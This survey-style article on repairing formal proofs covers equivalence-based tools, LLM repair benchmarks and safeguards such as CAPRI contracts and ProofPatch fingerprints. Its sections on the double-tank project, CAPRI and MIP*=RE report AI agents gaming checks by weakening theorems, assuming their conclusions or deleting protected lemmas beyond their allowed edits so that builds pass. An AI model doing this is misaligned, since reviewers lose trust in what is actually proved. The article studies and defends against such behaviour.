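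There may be several equivalences between two types, and somebody has to choose the right one. Suppose a type has the constructors `allow` and `deny`, and someone replaces them with true and false. Mapping `allow` to true gives an equivalence, and so does mapping it to false. If the rest of the system takes true to mean that a request is allowed, the second mapping produces valid theorems about the opposite decision. When PUMPKIN Pi reordered the constructors of the small programming language, a person had to pick the intended order from a list of suggestions.

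### Several representations of the same thing

*Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (Viola, Fan and Ringer, 2023) extends the tool to types in which different values can stand for the same thing. One example is a queue. The simple version keeps the elements in one list, adding them at the front and removing them from the back, which is slow for a long list. A faster version uses two lists, l₁ and l₂, to represent the queue l₁ ++ rev(l₂), where rev reverses a list.

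The queue [1, 2] can then be either ([1, 2], []) or ([], [2, 1]). Converting the second pair to a single list and back may return the first, so the two types aren't equivalent in the earlier sense. They become equivalent if all pairs that represent the same queue count as equal. Mathematicians call the result a quotient. Rocq has no built-in quotient types, so Viola and colleagues use a setoid, which is a type together with a relation ~ that says which values count as equal. The two conditions become

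g(f(x)) ~ x and f(g(y)) ~ y,

and f and g must also respect the relations, so that if x ~ x′, then f(x) ~ f(x′).

This flexibility creates more work. Before Rocq can replace a value with an equivalent one inside a function call, it needs a proof that the function returns equivalent results for equivalent inputs. The extended tool found these proofs for adding to a queue and removing from it, but Viola and colleagues had to write them for two helper functions. No algorithm can find such proofs in every case. As with binary numbers, the repaired removal function was slow, and the fast version needed a separate proof that it gives equivalent results.

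The team also repaired proofs about integers and polynomials. In all three cases the representation changes but the mathematical object stays the same, so the extension doesn't help when a new specification requires different behaviour.

### Why the method works, and whether it could work in Lean

*Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (Plante, Paul and colleagues, October 2026) gave the method a mathematical foundation that explains why a configuration is enough to determine the repair.

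Consider types C that have a chosen element z and a function s from C to C. Such a type is an algebra for the pattern "zero and successor". Unary numbers form one, with 0 and the successor function. Binary numbers form another, with binary zero and the function that adds 1 in binary. A homomorphism between two algebras is a function h that respects this structure:

h(z) = z′ and h(s(x)) = s′(h(x)).

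An algebra is initial if there is exactly one homomorphism from it to each algebra of the same pattern. The unary and binary numbers are both initial, so there is one homomorphism, h, from unary to binary and one, k, from binary to unary. Applying h and then k is a homomorphism from the unary numbers to themselves, and so is the identity function. Since there can be only one, k(h(x)) = x, and the same argument gives h(k(y)) = y. The equivalence therefore follows once someone has chosen the pattern and shown that both types are initial.

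So does the repair. A function defined by recursion on unary numbers consists of a value for zero and a rule for going from one number to the next. If fold(x) is the result for a unary number x, and fold′ uses the same value and rule on binary numbers, then

fold(x) = fold′(h(x)).

The repaired function therefore gives the same results as the old one. The old type appears in it only if it appears in the value or the rule, and the same method can replace it there too. Plante and colleagues extend the argument to proofs by induction, and show that a configuration amounts to a structure-preserving equivalence of this kind. This makes precise which changes the method covers, though the method still needs an equivalence.

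They also develop the theory for infinite objects such as streams, which no existing repair tool of this kind supports. A program can't build a whole stream, but it can read its first element and access the rest. The theory therefore uses coalgebras, which describe a type by what a program can observe about its values instead of how to build them. Two definitions of streams can be equivalent even if one returns the first element and the rest separately and the other returns them as a pair.

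The most useful result for AI-written libraries may be that the method does not need univalence, a principle under which equivalent types are equal. Researchers had thought that the correctness conditions for repair depended on univalence, which contradicts Lean's logic. Plante and colleagues remove that obstacle with new proofs, checked in the proof assistant Agda, but the paper doesn't include a Lean tool.

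If someone builds one, a language model could propose the configuration and the tool could apply it to thousands of proofs. Plante and colleagues suggest this general kind of combination. A reviewer would still have to check that the configuration matches the intended change, but that is far less to read than thousands of separately repaired proofs.

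## Language models that repair proofs: what the tests show

PUMPKIN Pi can repair a proof only if someone can describe how the old and new types correspond. A language model can try to fix any broken proof without such a description, and the proof assistant checks the result. But nobody can tell in advance which repairs will succeed, so researchers have to find out by testing.

The tests measure different things because researchers use "repair" in two senses. For Plante and colleagues, it means adapting a proof after something it depends on has changed. In many benchmarks, it means correcting any incorrect proof, which may be a model's own failed attempt or a correct proof that researchers deliberately broke. After a library change, the fix often depends on what changed, and that information may be in another file or in a version of the library that the model has never seen.

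### The repair loop

Nearly all current systems work in roughly this way:

1. A program called a harness gives the model the broken proof, the error message, the goal at that point and some of the nearby library text.
2. The model proposes an edit.
3. The harness applies the edit and runs the proof assistant.
4. If the proof still fails, the harness sends the new error back to the model, and the loop continues until the proof passes or the budget runs out.

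Stoskopf's summer-school lecture *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (2026) says that the harness must also keep a record of earlier attempts and search the library, so that the loop can run for hours or days.

In the earlier proof, a new `simp` lemma changed the goal to `a + a = b`, so the next line, `rw [h]`, failed. The model would receive this goal, the assumption `h : twice a = b`, and Lean's message that `twice a` doesn't occur in the goal. It could replace the last line with `exact h`, which Lean accepts because it can unfold `twice a` to `a + a`. That repair would break if someone redefined `twice n` as `2 * n`. Replacing the whole script with `simpa using h` would be less likely to break, but the loop stops at the first proof that Lean accepts.

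The approach goes back to *Baldur* (2023), a system for Isabelle that Ringer co-authored. One model wrote whole proofs, and a second model made one attempt to repair each failed proof. This added 266 correct proofs, or 4.2% of the test set. Any second attempt would have helped somewhat, so the team also compared repair with using the same number of attempts to write new proofs. Repair still did better, and the error message was crucial to the gain.

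The loop's success therefore depends on how informative the checker's feedback is. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent had 30 minutes to write and verify an interpreter for 47 instructions of a RISC-V processor. It finished in Rocq but not in Dafny, a language that relies on an automatic solver for its proofs. Rocq shows exactly which goal remains, whereas a solver that runs out of time gives the model little information for fixing the proof. This was only one comparison, but Lean proofs that exceed their heartbeat limit probably cause a similar problem.

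### APE-Bench: tasks from Mathlib's history

In *APE-Bench I*, Xin, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from changes people had made to Mathlib. They split 19,867 commits from August 2023 to March 2025 into single-file edits, discarded trivial or very long ones, and kept 10,928 whose finished version compiled. A model then read each edit and wrote an instruction describing its purpose. The model under test gets the instruction and the file as it was before the edit, and has to produce a patch.

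Compiling isn't enough to pass, since a patch that only added a comment would compile too. A second model therefore acts as a judge and decides whether the patch does what the instruction asks. In the 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged each patch four times, and the majority decided. These were some of the scores:

| Model | Some patch compiled | The judge also approved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 18.8% | 18.0% |
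| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (thinking mode) | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.3% | 12.6% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 6.7% |

o3-mini came first on compilation alone, but more than half of its apparent successes didn't do the task. The judge rejected almost nothing that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written, which may be partly because the judge was the same model.

The percentages are also more generous than they look. Each model wrote n = 20 patches per task. If c of them were good, the task's score was the chance that a random selection of k = 16 contains at least one good patch:

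1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches out of n. A single good patch out of 20 gives 1 − 969/4845 = 0.8, so the task counts as 80% solved. A maintainer would still have to find the good patch among the others that compile. Even with this advantage, every model scored close to zero on edits of more than 50 lines.

Those scores are now out of date. Xin and colleagues later rebuilt the benchmark with 100 tasks from Mathlib commits of 6–12 January 2026, and let the models work as agents in a repair loop, with up to 100 turns and $3 per task. Gemini 3 Flash completed 47% of the tasks, GPT-5.2 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 24%. The ranking mostly reflects the models' prices, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often made more progress per turn early on but used up the $3 sooner.

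The harness also made a large difference. The team's own agent program scored 15 to 23 percentage points higher than Claude Code and Codex, two general coding agents, with the same models. It compiled the file automatically after every edit, while the other two had to request each check separately and used more of the budget on long prompts. Removing the library search tool lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by only two points.

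In one task, Gemini 3 Flash had to shorten the proof that the square root function is continuous and add three new facts about the function's behaviour at infinity. It finished in 32 turns and about eight minutes, at a cost of $0.79. Along the way it got stuck because `rw [sqrt]` kept failing. Mathlib makes the definition of `sqrt` irreducible, which stops many tactics from unfolding it. On turn 26 the agent switched to `unfold sqrt`, which worked.

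These three models are also out of date. GPT-6-astra, which added new optimisations to the Lean version of CompCert, is from a later generation than GPT-5.2, and nobody seems to have published APE-Bench scores for models released in the second half of 2026. The 47% reflects what agents could do in early 2026, and current agents may do better.

### Where the judges went wrong

The 2026 version uses three GPT-5.2 judges. To test them, an expert assessed 64 of the agents' solutions, and the judges agreed with the expert on 58. They wrongly accepted four and wrongly rejected two.

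Two of the mistakes would matter a great deal in a library. One task asked for a single new fact about a type of module. The agent added it but also deleted 15 existing lemmas, rewrote eight proofs and renamed six lemmas that other files might use. All three judges accepted the patch, giving improved clarity from the refactoring as one reason. In another case, all three accepted a patch that cut the file off in the middle of a theorem and removed 15 helper lemmas. The expert noted that this file couldn't compile, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that all 64 solutions had passed the compiler first.

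Checking more than the edited file would catch some of this damage automatically. At least in the 2025 version, Lean compiled only that file. A full build of Mathlib would fail if another of its files still needed a deleted lemma, but not if only outside projects used it.

APE-Bench's tasks come from real library changes, but they don't reproduce real breakage. The file usually works at the start, and the agent has to add something, reorganise the file or fix a specific mistake. In the talk abstract *Agent-Based Automated Proof Engineering in Real Formal Libraries*, Wenda Li, one of the benchmark's authors, lists adapting to changing dependencies among the activities that existing benchmarks largely leave out. APE-Bench is a good test of whether an agent can follow a maintainer's instruction, but not of whether it can repair the rest of Mathlib after someone improves the definition of a ring.

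### Proofs damaged on purpose

Two other benchmarks start with errors. *ProofRepairBench* has 127 problems in Lean, each with an incorrect proof and an error message. Its motivation is that systems that write a whole proof in one go rarely get every detail right but may come close. This kind of repair is part of writing a new proof and doesn't require a library to have changed.

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, made the errors themselves. Libraries such as Mathlib keep finished proofs and not the failed attempts behind them, so examples of errors with their corrections are scarce. Reichel, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Proof Repair Infrastructure for Supervised Models*, had earlier worked on a large dataset of repairs. For the new dataset, called APRIL, the team took 39,492 correct proofs and damaged them in four ways:

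- They replaced a lemma with a similar one that doesn't quite fit.
- They replaced up to three tactics with related ones, such as `ring` for `nlinarith`.
- They deleted a line and had a language model guess it.
- They deleted up to half of the proof and had the model write a new ending.

They kept the 260,125 results that Lean rejected. All of them use one fixed version, Lean 4.22.0-rc4.

The tests used 1,835 damaged proofs, with a single attempt at each. The following table compares two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model specialised in Lean, and shows what training on APRIL did for the smaller one (8B and 32B mean 8 and 32 billion parameters):

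| Damage | 8B model | 8B model trained on APRIL | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lemma | 12.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| Wrong tactic | 19.6% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| One line guessed | 20.0% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| New ending guessed | 19.4% | 20.8% | 32.6% |
| All | 15.5% | 34.6% | 26.8% |

Training more than doubled the overall score, but nearly all of the gain was on proofs with wrong lemmas or wrong tactics. On proofs with guessed lines or endings, the trained model did about as well as before training and worse than the larger model. It may have learned to reverse the swaps that produced the dataset. A much weaker general model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 1.1% to 27.4% with the same training. These scores are all for small open models without a loop, so they are weak evidence of what a current agent would achieve.

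When someone changes the assumptions of a Mathlib theorem, scripts that use it can fail in the same way as APRIL's wrong-lemma cases, sometimes many lines later. But in APRIL the right lemma still exists under its old name and the original proof still works, so restoring that proof is always a solution. That isn't an option when a library change has broken the original proof.

### Proving existing theorems again

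In some studies, researchers remove working proofs from existing projects and ask a model to write new ones. The theorem statements and everything around them stay the same, so nothing has broken. The results are still relevant to maintenance, because if a model can prove a theorem from scratch, it can replace a broken proof no matter how that proof failed.

In *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) tested five models on theorems from two Rocq projects. They used 187 theorems about Haskell's basic library from hs-to-coq and 579 from Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems. Each model had one attempt at each theorem, without feedback from the proof checker.

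Models proved many more theorems when they were given nearby library text. On hs-to-coq, o4-mini proved 51.9% of the theorems when it had the earlier part of the file and the definitions and lemmas used in the original proof, but only 27.8% with neither. On Verdi, removing both cut GPT-4o's success rate from 30.6% to 6.6%. o4-mini proved one Verdi theorem in four tactics instead of the original 29 by using the theorem just before it, which is nearly the same statement in reverse. However, some of the longer proofs that models produced for Verdi were identical to the originals, which are public, so the models may have memorised them.

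*Proof Repair Utilizing Large Language Models* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) reported much higher scores on 21,000 lines of Rocq about Copland, a language for remote attestation. In remote attestation, one computer gives another evidence about the software it is running. The system, which used GPT-4, proved just over 60% of the sampled lemmas at the first attempt, 90% after one more prompt from the user and 97% within three attempts. A project summary, *Metrics for Large Language Model-Generated Proofs in a High-Assurance Application Domain*, explains that GPT-4 recreated proofs that people had already written, as a first step towards repair, so these weren't repairs either. People could give hints between attempts, so the 97% doesn't measure what the model could do alone.

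A larger test from February 2026 suggests that the right context helps newer models too. VeriSoftBench, from the UToPiA group, has 500 theorems from 23 real Lean projects, mostly about software. The best model proved 41% when it got the definitions and lemmas each theorem depends on, and 35% when it got the whole source file and had to find them itself.

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) reports a very small test from the second half of 2026. The researchers deleted two proofs about a thruster controller and asked OpenAI's Codex agent to restore them, with a written plan and a similar proof still in the file. On one of the two, all four attempts failed. When the agent also received an algebraic identity containing a 46-digit number, it proved both theorems at the first attempt, in 84 and 94 seconds. Two of the failed attempts had already stated this identity correctly, so not having it doesn't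 explain every failure. The researchers didn't keep the error messages, so nobody knows where those two attempts went wrong.

### Writing for a version the model hasn't learned

Language models learn Lean mostly from text written before their training ended. Mathlib has since renamed lemmas and Lean has changed some tactics, so models use lemmas that no longer exist and tactics that no longer behave as expected. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared the training cut-offs of recent leading models with the release dates of Lean and Mathlib, and found that every cut-off came before the latest releases.

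The same paper gives an idea of how fast this knowledge goes out of date. Its authors took 194 long, self-contained proofs of competition problems that worked in Lean 4.19, and compiled them with later versions:

| Lean version | Proofs that still worked |
|---|---|
| 4.20.1 | 194 |
| 4.22.0 | 187 |
| 4.26.0 | 141 |
| 4.29.0 | 140 |

After ten monthly releases of Lean, 28% of the 194 proofs had stopped working, and most of them broke between versions 4.22 and 4.26. A model that had learned all 194 perfectly would still get more than a quarter of them wrong in Lean 4.29. Proofs that an agent had shortened lasted better, with 166 still working, but the longer originals lasted better on a second set of competition problems.

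A library can also lag behind the models. hs-to-coq needs a Rocq version from 2019, and most of its code doesn't work in later ones. Bayazıt and colleagues therefore had to tell the models which version they were writing for, and whether to use the old arithmetic tactic `omega` instead of its replacement, `lia`. Keeping a library on an old version avoids breakage, but models may then write code that is too new for it.

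The repair loop deals with part of this problem. If a model uses a lemma that Mathlib has renamed, Lean gives the new name as long as the deprecated alias still exists. Otherwise, Lean reports an unknown name, and the agent can search the current library. A changed definition is harder to handle because the error message shows only the effect of the change.

Research on ordinary software suggests that giving the model that missing information can help. *DepRepair* (2026) tested repairs on 95 real cases in which a package update had broken a program that used the package. With GPT-5.5, the system fixed 89.5% of them in a single call to the model, matching or beating agents that could read and edit the program over many turns. It did this by selecting the relevant parts of the package's changes for the model. Pasting in the raw changes worked badly, and the model returned no patch in 32 cases,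 compared with 10. An agent repairing proofs could use the same kind of evidence, since each change to Mathlib is public and includes its author's repairs to Mathlib's own proofs.

Some version problems can be fixed without a language model, and Axiom Math's *repair_proofs* tool does this with fixed rules. Lean 4.29 changed how far Lean looks inside definitions when it compares two expressions. If a proof fails for this reason, one rule switches the old behaviour back on. Another rule allows undeclared names to become new variables, and a third puts `sorry` where a proof is unfinished. These rules can get a file to compile again quickly, but a theorem with `sorry` in it is no longer proved, and the settings the rules add are the kind of technical debt that Mathlib counts every week.

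### Repairs after real upgrades

The best evidence on real breakage comes from an archive rather than a benchmark. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes a collection of 211 Lean projects with 3.2 million lines, which AI agents maintain. AI systems wrote 102 of the projects, people wrote 70, and the rest are mixed. At each upgrade, the agents compile the unchanged projects with the new version of Lean and Mathlib, and then repair those that fail. (An "rc" is a release candidate, a trial version published before the final one.)

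| Upgrade of Lean | Projects | Failed to compile |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 (75%) |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 (64%) |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 (70%) |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 (13%) |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 (2%) |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 (51%) |

A project fails if even one of its proofs fails, so these percentages don't mean that most proofs broke. The archive's projects average about 920 definitions and theorems. If every project were that size and breakages were independent, a 51% failure rate would require only about one item in 1,300 to break. The true share of broken items is probably higher, because breakages cluster and many projects are smaller than average, but it may still be well under 1%.

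After the agents' first round of repairs in the last upgrade, the projects still needed work to fit together, including updates to supporting code, before the whole archive compiled. Lean Pool doesn't accept `sorry` and bans the command that changes Lean's settings, so the agents couldn't rely on the shortcuts in Axiom Math's tool.

Many of the repairs may have been easy, since renamed lemmas and small syntax changes cause most breakage after a Lean upgrade. The table counts failed projects but doesn't separate breakage of this kind from proofs that needed a new argument. The account also comes from the person who runs the archive, who wrote one page of the paper and had AI write nearly all the rest.

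A successful build also doesn't show that the agents left every theorem's statement unchanged. *CAPRI* (2026), which describes a repair system for Isabelle, calls a repair a "false success" if it makes the build pass by changing something outside the part the agent was allowed to edit.

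## The double-tank project: when repairs change what is proved

A repair can produce a clean build by changing the theorem instead of fixing its proof. This happened gradually in an Isabelle project about a water-tank controller. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues worked on the proofs with ChatGPT and found that the main theorem no longer established what they had set out to prove. They rebuilt the project under stricter rules and describe the work in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026).

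### The controller and its proofs

A pump fills an upper tank, which drains into a lower one, and from there the water flows out. At regular intervals the controller measures the levels and sets the pump for the next interval. It has four requirements to meet:

- **Safety:** neither tank overflows.
- **Settling:** after the target level changes, the system reaches a steady state near the new target within a fixed time.
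- **Stable tracking:** it stays there as long as the target stays the same.
- **Availability:** it behaves acceptably for long enough over the period observed.

The project began with nine Isabelle files that contained the definitions and main theorem statements but left ten proofs unfinished. The team tried ChatGPT's suggestions in throwaway copies of the project, ran the full build each time, and used the error messages for the next attempt. The archive has 59 substantially different versions, 23 stable and 36 broken.

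Some of the failures came from outside the proof, such as a placeholder that still needed a definition or a statement that needed rewording. At this stage, nothing restricted edits to definitions and statements. The project grew to 16 files and about 6,250 lines, with no `sorry` and no added axioms, and Isabelle accepted all of it.

### Sixteen changed declarations

The team then compared this version with the original outline. Of the outline's 100 named definitions, theorems and other declarations, 84 still had the same formal content. The other 16 had changed:

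| What changed | Declarations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 4 | They now have definitions, each of which commits the project to one interpretation |
| Assumptions about the tanks and pump | 4 | The argument is sounder but covers fewer situations |
| The safety limit | 6 | A tank filled exactly to capacity now counts as safe |
| The main theorems | 2 | Three of the four requirements are now assumptions |

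Some of these changes were necessary, since a placeholder eventually needs a definition. The change to the main theorems was the most serious. In simplified notation, with p for the system's parameters and t for a record of its behaviour over time, it looks like this:

```text
intended:  admissible(p), closed_loop(p, t)
           ⟹  safe(t), settles(t), tracks(t), available(t)

drifted:   admissible(p), settles(t), tracks(t), available(t)
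           ⟹  safe(t), settles(t), tracks(t), available(t)
```

The drifted theorem assumes settling, tracking and availability and also lists them among its conclusions, so only safety still needs a proof. Isabelle's kernel correctly accepts this because every statement implies itself. The kernel checks the proof against the current statement and keeps no record of earlier versions. Even such a record wouldn't justify rejecting the theorem, since a theorem with more assumptions is still a theorem. But the project published the result as `double_tank_end_to_end_assurance`, which suggests that all four requirements were proved.

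A one-symbol change to the safety limit, from < to ≤, allowed the water level to equal the tank's capacity. If the capacity is 100 cm, a level of exactly 100 cm used to violate the requirement, but now the program that monitors the running system reports `Monitor_OK`. The theorems about the monitor remained provable because the requirement and the monitor had changed together.

The definition of `closed_loop` also caused trouble because it accepted a record if the system could reach each recorded state individually. So a record in which a tank goes from nearly empty to nearly full in a millisecond might qualify, although no real run looks like that.

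ChatGPT and the developer share responsibility for the drift, since the developer chose which version to continue from after each round. Woodcock and colleagues describe the edits as locally reasonable, and they classified the changes themselves. A co-author later re-examined the 16 declarations, but nobody outside the team has.

### Returning to the original statements

To rescue the project, the team went back to the nine original files and used the 16-file version for lemmas and lessons from failed attempts. They divided the work into ten goals and proved them in order, from the behaviour of the tanks up to the main theorem. Each goal had a contract listing what a repair could edit, usually a single proof when that was enough. If a goal needed a new definition or a different statement, the developer first had to approve a broader contract.

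The contract for the last goal allowed edits to four named files. Two attempts failed because they used unavailable facts and methods, including `nlinarith`, a Lean tactic. The third passed, and Isabelle accepted the finished reconstruction on 31 July 2026.

The main theorem now has all four requirements as conclusions and none as an explicit assumption. However, it still assumes that t is a valid record of the closed loop, and the new definition of a valid record includes strict safety and uniform tracking. The theorem therefore still assumes part of what it has to establish, through this definition. The team has not yet proved that the modelled pump, sampling and controller produce only valid records. Woodcock and colleagues say so openly and list this proof as a separate goal.

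### CAPRI: limiting what a repair can edit

The contracts come from CAPRI, the same team's repair system. It accepts a repair under this rule:

Accept(R, R′, C) ⇔ Build(R′) and Conforms(R, R′, C)

R is the original project, R′ the repaired one and C the contract. Build(R′) means that Isabelle accepts the repaired project. Conforms(R, R′, C) means that the differences between the two versions are ones the contract allows. A simplified contract for one of the double-tank proofs might look like this:

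```yaml
theorem: plant_preserves_nonnegative_levels
may_edit: only its proof, in Double_Tank_Plant.thy
forbidden: [sorry, oops, axiomatization, oracle]
```

The forbidden commands would let a file build with a theorem missing or unproved. Everything outside the editable proof must stay the same, byte for byte. A separate program checks this and rejects even harmless reformatting. This strict rule is easy to check because nobody has to decide which changes matter.

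*CAPRI* reports an experiment with twelve failed proofs from four Isabelle developments that its authors maintain. Six of the failures came from the projects' history, and the researchers created the other six by removing working proofs. They ran five workflows three times on each proof, for a total of 180 runs, all with GPT-5.6. In four workflows, the model saw the whole file and could propose edits anywhere in it, although the contract allowed changes only to the proof. In the fifth, it could return only a new proof.

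| What the model could edit | Isabelle's error message | Attempts | Valid repairs | Accepted by Isabelle, but protected text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | Never | 1 | 22 of 36 | 0 |
| Whole file | From the start | 1 | 24 of 36 | 0 |
| Whole file | From the start | Up to 4 | 31 of 36 | 3 |
| Whole file | After a failed attempt | Up to 4 | 32 of 36 | 3 |
| Proof only | From the start | Up to 4 | 29 of 36 | 0 |

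Isabelle accepted 144 final candidates, but six of these had altered protected text, leaving 138 valid repairs. In 31 other runs, the model failed to find a proof but left the protected text unchanged. The remaining five runs produced either unusable output or a candidate that both broke the contract and failed to build.

In one of the six cases, the model added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption, just as in the double-tank project. In the other five, it deleted protected text near the proof. The results for individual tasks imply that at least four of the six cases involved the same theorem, which no workflow repaired within its contract. There are few cases, but they suggest that a model is most likely to change the problem when it can't solve it. If so, the overall rate of 4% understates the risk for difficult repairs.

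The fairest comparison of whole-file and proof-only editing uses the workflows that had up to four attempts and the error message from the start. Whole-file editing produced 31 valid repairs and proof-only editing produced 29. The difference comes entirely from one lemma about renaming, which the whole-file workflow repaired in two of three runs and the proof-only workflow in none. The researchers' own repair changed only the proof, so a proof-only repair was possible. The model may have needed to see more of the file.

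Proof-only editing used about 14% more tokens, but no contract violations reached Isabelle. In a later, exploratory run with examples of successful repairs, it produced 33 valid repairs out of 36. That run used a different provider, and the improvement could be due to chance.

*CAPRI* recommends proof-only editing as the default, which seems sensible for routine breakage. But when a repair needs a new import or a changed definition, someone has to widen the contract. The experiment covered only twelve tasks and one model, so it can't show how often models make unauthorised edits in general.

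Other teams have built similar safeguards. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rocq system for proofs about real-time scheduling. The system compares the parsed structure of the file before and after the agent's work, and the only changes it allows are a new proof and imports from two trusted libraries. In *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote more than 994,000 lines of Lean about finite groups. Before an agent starts proving, the system records a hash of every existing statement, which is a short code computed from the statement's content, and it rejects the agent's work if any hash changes. The hashes come from the kernel's version of each statement, because Lean code can change what a statement means without changing its source text.

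### ProofPatch: keeping track of what a reviewer approved

These checks protect statements during one task. Over a longer period, people have good reasons to change definitions, and each change may affect theorems that a reviewer has already approved. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean tool that identifies which approvals need to be reviewed again.

When a reviewer approves a theorem, ProofPatch stores a fingerprint of the statement and of the definitions beneath it. It computes the fingerprint after Lean has expanded the notation and filled in everything the author left implicit. For a theorem or definition d, the full fingerprint is

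R(d) = H(F(d), {(u, R(u)) : u ∈ D(d)})

H is a hash function. F(d) is the fingerprint of d's statement, together with its body if d is a definition. D(d) is the set of things in the same project that d refers to outside its proof. R(d) includes R(u) for every u in D(d), so a change to any statement or definition that a theorem's statement depends on, even indirectly, also changes the theorem's fingerprint R(d).

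This would catch the earlier drift, where someone redefined `twice n` as `n + n + n` and `twice_add` still passed. F(`twice`) changes, so R(`twice`) and R(`twice_add`) change too, and ProofPatch would send the approval of `twice_add` back to the reviewer.

Che and colleagues give an example of a change that is harder to spot. The function `clamp lo hi x` moves a number x into the range from lo to hi. Someone changes its definition from `max lo (min hi x)` to `min hi (max lo x)`. The two agree whenever lo ≤ hi, but for lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7 the old version gives 5 and the new one gives 0. Every proof in the file still works. ProofPatch stores rejections the same way as approvals, and it returns five of the six approvals and the only rejection to the reviewers. Three of the returned approvals are for theorems about a function `score`, which uses `clamp` internally. The reviewers can then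 confirm that all six returned decisions still stand. ProofPatch also blocks the change itself, because a reviewer had locked the definition of `clamp`.

To see how often approvals would come back in practice, the researchers used 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files. They pretended that a reviewer had approved every theorem in the earlier version of each pair, 12,898 approvals in all. ProofPatch returned 118 of them, or 0.9%. The table compares this with methods that look only at the source text:

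| Method | Returned | Unnecessarily | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the text of each statement | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Also compare the text of everything it names | 308 | 237 | 47 |
| Also compare the surrounding commands | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Return every approval in a changed file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for ProofPatch follow from how the researchers defined a necessary return. They counted a return as necessary if the statement or something it depends on had changed in a way that Lean's kernel can't reduce to the old version by computation. By that standard, changing `twice n` from `n + n` to `2 * n` would send approvals back even though the function is the same. In a similar case, which accounts for 27 of the 118 theorems, a commit changed `open Classical` to `open scoped Classical` above a definition. This affected how Lean evaluates a condition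 inside the definition, but the theorems still stated the same facts. Since the approvals were invented, nobody reviewed the 118 theorems again, and it isn't known how many had changed in a way that would matter to a reviewer.

The 0.9% figure also leaves out the changes that cause the most work in other projects. Moving to a new version of Lean or Mathlib sends every approved statement in a file back for review, and so does editing any file it imports from the same project. The test avoided this by checking all pairs against one fixed version of Mathlib. As the tool stands, a project that followed Lean's monthly releases would have to review all its approved statements again twelve times a year. In a large library whose files depend on each other, statements would need review even more often.

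### When the specification ought to change

Che and colleagues also tested whether ProofPatch could stop an AI agent from changing locked statements. They altered 50 theorems, making most of them false, then locked them and asked the open model Qwen3.5-122B to prove them. Across 344 runs, including ordinary repairs, ProofPatch accepted no file with a changed locked statement or a `sorry`. In one run, the model restored an assumption that the researchers had removed and that the proof needed. ProofPatch correctly rejected the edit, since the model had no permission to change the statement, but in a real project the theorem would have needed that correction.

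*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean to prove a published theorem from quantum complexity theory. An early version of the main theorem assumed its own conclusion. On 29 April 2026, only one `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, remained, but 114 of the 283 tracked statements were still not fully formalised. The agents had lowered the `sorry` count partly by turning missing steps into assumptions. Restoring the intended statements raised the count to ten, and the agents then finished the proofs.

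The published theorem was also wrong in two details. It required a number k to be at least md, where m and d describe the polynomials involved, but the proof needs k to be at least 400md. The original condition also allowed k = 0 when d = 0, so the Lean theorem adds the assumption 0 < k. Both corrections strengthen the theorem's assumptions, as did the drift in the double-tank project, so a tool that only compares versions would flag all of these edits without identifying which were improvements.

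In Lu and colleagues' project, agents wrote 25 notes on places where the paper and the Lean version disagreed, and human supervisors decided whether to correct the paper, repair the Lean version or leave both alone. At the end, one of the original paper's authors checked the main theorem, and the team reviewed the definitions the theorem depends on.

Few projects have that much expert attention. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes an AI-written Lean library of 986,391 lines for research in economics and computation. People can approve statements on a dashboard, and the library stores each approval with a hash of the statement. But Garg reports that people have made little use of the dashboard, and that most of the library's intended users don't know enough Lean to judge the translations. Even Garg, who set up the library, couldn't easily tell whether one of its definitions was right. An approved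 statement can also depend on a definition that nobody has checked, such as the library's version of convexity. ProofPatch's fingerprints would reveal a later change to that definition, but not a mistake that was there from the start.

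## Grothendieck's vanishing theorem: an expert review of AI-written Lean

Even when an AI-written library proves the intended theorem, its supporting definitions and lemmas may be hard for others to use. Ilin and Nugent (2026) studied this problem in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*. AI agents formalised a theorem from algebraic geometry, and an expert reviewed the code by Mathlib's standards. The agents then responded to the review, and the same expert reviewed the result.

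The theorem is about sheaves. A sheaf of abelian groups on a space X assigns a group to each open subset, such as the group of continuous real-valued functions on it, and matching pieces on smaller subsets fit together into one piece on a larger subset. For n ≥ 1, the cohomology group Hⁿ(X, F) of a sheaf F measures obstacles to building something over the whole space from local pieces. Grothendieck's vanishing theorem states that

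Hⁿ(X, F) = 0 whenever n > dim X

for every sheaf F of abelian groups on a Noetherian space X, which is a space whose closed subsets can't keep shrinking forever. To find the dimension, one looks for the longest chain of irreducible closed subsets, each strictly inside the next. (A closed subset is irreducible if it isn't the union of two smaller ones.)

### Nine days to a proof without `sorry`

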